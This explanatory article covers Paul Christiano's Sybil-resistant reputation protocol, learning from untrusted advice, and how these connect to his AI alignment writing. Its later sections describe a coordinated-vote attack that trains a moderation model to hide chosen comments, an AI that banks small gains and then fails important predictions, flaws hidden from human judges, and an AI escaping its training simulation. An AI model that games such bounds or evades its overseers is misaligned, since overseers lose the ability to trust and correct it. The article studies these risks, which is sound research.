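Both systems need the same voters to vote repeatedly on one user's decisions, so that the user can learn from experience whom to believe. In Christiano's favour game, a user rarely hears from the same stranger twice, so users cannot learn this way. His system does not need repeat voters, but he acknowledged in 2014 that its bounds on the damage per Sybil are weaker as a result.

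EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks, passes trust along chains of users. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) describes it as a random walk. The walk starts from a set of users whom the operators trust, moves from each user to someone that user has had good dealings with, and occasionally restarts. A user's reputation is the share of time the walk spends on them. An attacker can create fake accounts (Sybils) that exchange praise with his main account, so that a walk that reaches him keeps coming back until it restarts. In Traupman's simulations, 50 Sybils more than doubled an attacker's reputation.

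| System | Main assumptions | Protection against Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's protocol | Members of H report truthfully; their payoffs are balanced or they can pay each other | Damage limited per account, but not in total |
| Influence limiter | The user later rates the items; raters recur; at most n Sybils | Total immediate damage of at most c |
| DSybil | Items are good or bad; users stay for a long time; a few honest voters cover most good items | At most order D log M bad recommendations |
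| EigenTrust | The operators choose a trusted starting set | No proven limit; simulated attacks succeed |

Recent designs often combine several signals. In the system Prost proposed for scientific publishing in November 2026, an author's rank depends on the weakest of several reputation scores, so inflating only one score achieves nothing. In simulations, large networks of fake identities lost rank, but honest authors' ranks also matched the quality of their work less closely. Prost has specified the system but not built it. His survey also covers Community Notes on the social network X, which selects notes that users from different camps rate as helpful. Christiano's rule does not require such agreement and lets each group follow its own taste.

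### Incentives to report honestly

The theorem assumes that users in H report their payoffs honestly, but they are not rewarded for doing so. In the protocol with payments, a user who understates a payoff pays less or receives more, so honest users always have a short-term reason to lie.

Christiano replies that a greedy liar soon runs out of partners. The best lie is a modest one that still leaves others better off, and a community where everyone lied this way could still do well. He admits that people may misjudge how much to lie. Suppose an item is worth 0.3 to its seller and 0.7 to a buyer. If both are honest, the price is 0.5 and they split the gain equally, with 0.2 each. If only the buyer lies and claims a value of 0.4, the price falls to 0.35 and the buyer gains 0.35. But if the seller also lies and claims 0.6, the trade appears to benefit no one, so it doesn't happen and the combined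 gain of 0.4 is lost.

A theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite shows that a better payment rule would not solve this in general. When a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, no voluntary scheme without outside subsidy can both ensure that they trade whenever both could gain and make honesty the best policy for each. Christiano sketches how the result carries over to his model. If the seller's cost and the buyer's value stay the same in every round, the guarantee for the pair requires them to trade whenever both can gain. If following the protocol were also each user's best policy, the average payment could serve as the price in a one-off sale, which would give a scheme that the theorem rules out. Given this obstacle, Christiano considered his result "an attractive compromise", and he hoped for honest incentives in special cases where the obstacle does not arise.

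Drineas, Nema and colleagues (2025) study such a case in *Trustworthy Reputation Games and Applications to Proof-of-Reputation Blockchains*. Users state how much they trust each of a fixed set of servers that maintain a blockchain, a shared public ledger. For each server that then follows the rules, the system creates a fixed number of coins and divides them among the users who said they trusted it, giving more to those who stated more trust. If the others state their true beliefs, a user can gain little by lying, and the possible gain shrinks as the number of users grows.

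This works because the ledger can show whether a server followed the rules. In the favour game only the recipient knows whether the favour helped, so reports can't be rewarded for matching a public fact. Drineas and colleagues also assume that users' beliefs are already roughly accurate, and they measure reputation only once. Christiano's users start with no knowledge of each other, and their partners can change at any time. The influence limiter also rewards honest ratings, but it too needs a later check, which the user's own rating provides.

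### Running the protocol in practice

When many pairs interact at once, a merchant who begins to cheat can cheat all his current customers before PLAN receives any warning, so PLAN's regret grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs, m. In some cases every protocol must have regret of at least order log m, and Christiano suspected that a better protocol could come close to that bound. For 1,000 simultaneous interactions, the natural logarithm of m is only about 7. He thought the dependence on m might disappear under realistic conditions.

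Computation is a more serious obstacle. Each user runs a full copy of the planner and keeps track of everyone else's wealth. Christiano called the 2014 algorithm "hopelessly undistributed". Each round requires solving a semidefinite program, which according to the dissertation takes more than quadratic time in the number of users. For a million users, that is more than a trillion steps per decision, up to constants. A trusted company could run a single copy for everyone, which would also remove the need for broadcasts and a separate source of random numbers, but each decision would take just as much computation.

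Christiano wanted each user's work to grow only with a power of the logarithm of the community's size. One idea was to replace the semidefinite program with random walks like those in EigenTrust, which need far less computation but are open to manipulation. If users shared the computation, manipulators would do some of it, so the method would have to tolerate false intermediate results or use cryptography to check them.

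Neither the 2014 paper nor the dissertation reports an implementation or an experiment, and nobody else appears to have published one. It is therefore unknown how much better the protocol would perform on real data than its worst-case bounds guarantee.

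## Untrusted advice and Christiano's alignment work

The reputation protocol decides whom to deal with. Chapter 4 of the dissertation covers how to choose whose advice to follow when the only evidence about the advisers comes from users who may be lying. The advisers, which Christiano calls experts, could be people, programs or simple rules such as "buy from the cheapest merchant who accepts returns".

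In each round, one user needs advice and the algorithm picks an expert. The user then reports the loss that each expert's advice would have caused, as a number between −1 and 1. Reporting a loss for every expert is realistic when the experts forecast something the user later sees, such as whether a parcel arrives on time. The benchmark is the total loss H would have had if all its members had followed the single expert who was best for them as a group.

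Sharing experience helps users a great deal. With a million experts and 100 rounds, a user who learns alone may lose about √(100 × ln 1,000,000) ≈ 37 more than they would have by following the best expert, with constants set to 1. If a thousand honest users knew each other and pooled their reports, the figure would be about 1.2 each. However, liars can also add reports if the pool is open to everyone.

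### A filter for every expert

Suppose six honest users and ten manipulators ask for advice ten times each. Each time, an honest user has a loss of 0 under rule A and 1 under rule B, while the manipulators report the opposite. The reported losses add up to 100 for A and 60 for B. A learner that picks the rule with the lower total follows B, and the honest users lose 60 that they would have avoided under A.

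The liars could do no harm if rule A were judged only on the honest users' rounds. Online learning handles this with a model called sleeping experts, in which each expert may sit out some rounds and the learner has to do nearly as well as that expert only in the rounds where it takes part. Christiano gives every expert its own filter, a second learning algorithm that sets how much the expert should count when a particular user asks. A filter does well if its expert beats the learner's current choices in the rounds where the expert counts.

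If the learner follows B, then A beats it by 1 in every honest round and trails it by 1 in every manipulator's round. A's filter learns to count A for the six honest users and leave it out for the other ten. The learner then switches to A when an honest user asks. It may still follow B when a manipulator asks, but this causes H no loss.

The proof combines two regret bounds. The filter's bound implies that an expert's lead over the learner in the rounds where it counts is nearly as large as its lead across all of H's rounds. The bound for sleeping experts implies that no expert can have a large lead in the rounds where it counts. So no expert can have a large lead across H's rounds, for any group H.

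One of Christiano's filters starts by counting every user fully and needs evidence to exclude anyone, so only the outsiders add to its regret. With M experts, the extra loss per user is at most of order

√(k(β + (log M)/N)).

In a large community, the second term is small (about 0.014 for a million experts and a thousand users), so the bound is roughly √(kβ). For k = 100 and β = 0.25, this is 5, or 0.05 per round. The bound grows with the square root of k, more slowly than PLAN's k^(2/3), because the algorithm has access to the loss that rejected advice would have caused and doesn't have to experiment.

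Manipulators can still weaken this bound by asking for advice all the time. If they raise the total number of rounds tenfold, the permitted loss grows from 5 to about 16. Another filter avoids this by starting from a prior probability that each user is honest. Its bound depends on the number of H's own rounds, not the total, so in the same example the permitted loss stays at about 6.5 if the prior is accurate. The dissertation's claim that the amount of malicious data doesn't matter therefore holds for this filter but not for PLAN's bound.

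### Using a social network

Both filters evaluate each user separately. A third also uses friendships between users. It applies the semidefinite method from PLAN, with a bonus for giving friends the same label, so evidence against one account also counts somewhat against its friends.

If everyone has d friends, β in the bound is replaced by

(the share of friendships that cross between H and outsiders) + (log d)/d.

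Christiano expected the crossing share to be far smaller than β, because people have few malicious friends even where malicious accounts are common. The table shows the extra loss per user, again setting constants to 1 and omitting the term for the number of experts.

| Information about users | 1 round each | 100 rounds each |
|---|---|---|
| No network, β = 0.25 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 150 friends each, 1% of friendships cross | 0.21 | 2.1 |
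| 10 friends each, 1% of friendships cross | 0.49 | 4.9 |

The guarantee is already useful to someone who asks for advice only once if each person has 150 friends, but with ten friends each, the term (log d)/d cancels nearly all of the benefit. Some term of this kind is unavoidable, because the friendships give the algorithm no information if the network consists of separate circles of d friends and only one member of each circle ever asks for advice. But Christiano saw no statistical reason for the logarithm and thought 1/d might be possible.

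The network also reduces the harm from fake accounts. Without it, each fake account adds 1 to the number of outsiders in the bound. With 150 friends per user, a fake account whose friends are all fake adds only about 0.033. An attacker who persuades honest users to accept friend requests does more damage, because each acceptance adds a crossing friendship.

### When users see only the option they chose

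A customer usually learns how one merchant behaved but not what the others would have done. This is called a bandit problem. Christiano extends his method to such problems, but with S options the regret grows by a factor of √S, and the bound is uninformative until each user has had about S rounds. That is acceptable when choosing between two or three options, but not among hundreds of merchants.

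He also proves that no algorithm can avoid this problem in general. In his construction, a coin toss for every user and every option decides whether the user's loss is 0 or 1 on the first try. Any later try by the same user has a loss of 1. (The dissertation's definition has 0 here, apparently a slip, since the proof uses 1.) Each user gets S/2 rounds. Any algorithm loses at least 1/2 per round on average.

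With 100 options and 1,000 users, each user has 50 rounds and can try at most half of the options, so some option is left untried by at least 500 users. For about 250 of them, the coin toss for that option came up 0. Let H be this group. Its members lost about 25 each, but they would have lost nothing if they had always chosen that option, because in the benchmark each of their rounds still counts as a first try.

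There are no liars in this example. The difficulty is that H shares a taste that nobody could have discovered in time.

Awerbuch and Kleinberg had proved a stronger bound for a similar problem in *Competitive collaborative learning* (2005), which Christiano names as an inspiration for his model and the work closest to it. They assume that at any given time, a resource has the same expected loss for every honest user, so one user's discovery is useful to all the others. This assumption fails in the coin-toss example because the tosses differ from user to user. It also fails if a merchant treats some customers well and cheats others, which a dishonest merchant has good reason to do.

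### Learning from untrusted raters

The dissertation's abstract mentions reviews and feedback "that are used to define learning systems' objectives". If dishonest users supply part of that feedback, a system can meet its objective perfectly and still harm honest users.

Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, proposed a practical system that learns from user feedback. A trusted moderator judges a small number of comments in an online discussion. A machine-learning model learns to predict the moderator's verdicts, using ordinary users' votes as evidence, then moderates most comments itself. The post made no claim about security. When someone asked why the system would withstand manipulation, Christiano replied that with a suitable learning algorithm, the model's predictions should be nearly as good on average as if it had ignored every manipulator's vote.

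A bound on average damage leaves room for targeted attacks. Someone could open several accounts and have them vote in a fixed pattern on comments that the moderator is certain to hide. Once the model associates the pattern with hiding, the attacker can repeat it on a comment he dislikes to get that comment hidden. When a reader raised this, Christiano answered that the regret bound still limits the average damage, but he agreed that the scheme would give attackers a reason to post large amounts of subtle spam.

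*Learning from untrusted data*, by Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, is listed in the dissertation's bibliography and covers what can be learned from a fixed data set when most of it may be false. If only a tenth of the data is genuine, liars can supply nine other batches that look just as plausible, and no algorithm can tell which is right. So their method returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and a little trusted data is enough to choose between them. The same three researchers also studied crowdsourcing in which workers rate each other's output and a manager checks a few items. The number of ratings needed from each person does not grow with the size of the crowd. Christiano's systems need no trusted manager, because users report their own losses and different groups can receive different advice.

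### The connection to AI alignment

Christiano worked on both subjects at the same time. He was writing about alignment by 2016, the year of the conference paper. After his doctorate in 2017, he went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). His dissertation's introduction and conclusion do not mention alignment, and their examples come from online marketplaces, ride-hailing and social networks.

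Christiano does draw a link to online learning in general. In Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, he asks what it should mean for an AI system to predict well. One possible answer is that it does well on new cases drawn from the same distribution as its training data. He finds this nearly impossible to use rigorously, because the real world rarely matches the training data. He prefers a regret bound, which covers any sequence of cases, but adds that his intellectual background may bias him.

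The post also explains why such a bound is probably not enough. Suppose an AI system has to predict as well as a human overall, and it scores 0.01 points better than the human on each of 10,000 trivial predictions. With that lead of 100 points, it could get 100 important predictions completely wrong, losing 1 point on each, and still match the human. The attack on the moderation system works in much the same way.

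As a remedy, Christiano suggested comparing the system with simple modifications of itself, though he called this approach unsatisfying. For example, a person who consulted the system but relied on their own judgment for important decisions would do much better than a system that wasted its lead on those decisions, so such a system would fail the comparison. PLAN's proof similarly compares the current pattern of dealings with adjusted versions of it. Christiano does not point out this similarity in the post, which never mentions reputation systems.

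Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd* looks even closer to the reputation work. Christiano imagines ten programs, each about as capable as a human. One or two are probably helpful and the rest may be malicious. Each program starts with a budget of points and can propose actions that it says the user would approve of. Any other program can challenge a proposal, and the two then argue before the user. If a challenge succeeds, the challenger gains points and the proposer loses them; otherwise the action goes ahead and the proposer gains points.

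Like the 2014 protocol, the scheme in the post involves an unknown honest minority and an internal currency, but its method is different and the post doesn't mention the protocol. The scheme depends on a human being able to judge arguments between very capable programs. Christiano says he does not know whether it would work, and he gives no theorem for it.

The dissertation's algorithms would not add much in this situation. If one trusted person can see how good each program's advice was, ordinary online learning already works even when nine of the ten advisers are malicious. Over 100 rounds, the bound on the extra loss is about √(100 × ln 10) ≈ 15. Christiano's filters become useful when the people judging the advice may also be dishonest, so the closest match in AI is a system trained on ratings from many people, some of whom want to corrupt it.

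### Losses too large to happen even once

Regret bounds allow mistakes as long as their total stays small compared with the number of rounds. PLAN even requires some mistakes, because it never cuts a pair off completely. Its regret is proportional to ρ, the largest possible loss, so a single enormous loss can make the guarantee useless.

Christiano raised this problem in 2014 with the example of a user who physically assaults another. The victim's payoff is −ρ*, far below any payoff possible between two honest users. Such an event is also very strong evidence, so he hoped for a bound in which ρ* is multiplied only by N, however long the system runs. For 1,000 users and a million rounds, this would reduce the multiple of ρ* from 100,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. He left the question open. Even the better bound would allow about one assault per user.

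*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) addresses failures that must never happen, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian at 65 miles per hour. Christiano assumes that a judge can recognise a catastrophe in a made-up situation, so the search for failures can begin before the system acts in the real world. Before each real episode, the procedure would search all possible situations for one where the system fails, add that failure to its training data with a penalty, and repeat until none remain. This process provably ends if the system learns well enough, but the search takes exponential time.

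A less demanding version uses a second AI as an adversary that tries to construct situations in which the first one fails. Christiano thought this could not work on its own. *Online Learning 2*, a post that discusses his approach, gives conditions under which a learner can avoid catastrophes, including a separate training phase in which failures do no harm. According to the post, this condition fails if an AI can escape its training simulation.

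In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano instead excludes catastrophes, considering only cases where no small number of decisions matters much. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on new data corrects it before the losses grow large. He notes that this argument formally resembles an online regret bound, but that one usually can't prove much of interest for neural networks.

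### Outcomes people cannot judge

The reputation theorem assumes that users know their own payoffs. A buyer can usually tell whether a parcel arrived, but may not be able to tell whether a long program written by an AI contains a hidden flaw. If every honest user reports a loss of 0 for flawed code, the algorithm will keep recommending the AI that wrote it. The real losses may then be very large even though the reported losses satisfy the bound.

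Christiano discusses this limit in *Learning with catastrophes*. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human, so he writes that the judge should be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. Arbital's post on online guarantees considers training a system on questions whose answers people know and then asking it questions they cannot answer. The system may learn to give the answer people would give, even where that answer is wrong. A regret bound cannot favour the correct answer without feedback that distinguishes it from the answer people would give.

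### When no group is honest

The theorem protects every honest group, but it gives no protection if there isn't one. A shopping site surely has some honest customers. It is less certain that a group of AI systems includes honest ones, especially if they are copies of one model, because a situation that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. If ten copies serve as the experts and all give the same disastrous advice, the regret is zero even though the disaster happens, because no expert gave better advice.

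Christiano says in his post on mixed crowds that perhaps none of the programs reliably wants to be helpful in every context. A program might help with code but give harmful advice about its own supervision. The reputation theorem requires members of H to follow the protocol throughout, so a program that is honest only some of the time does not belong to H.
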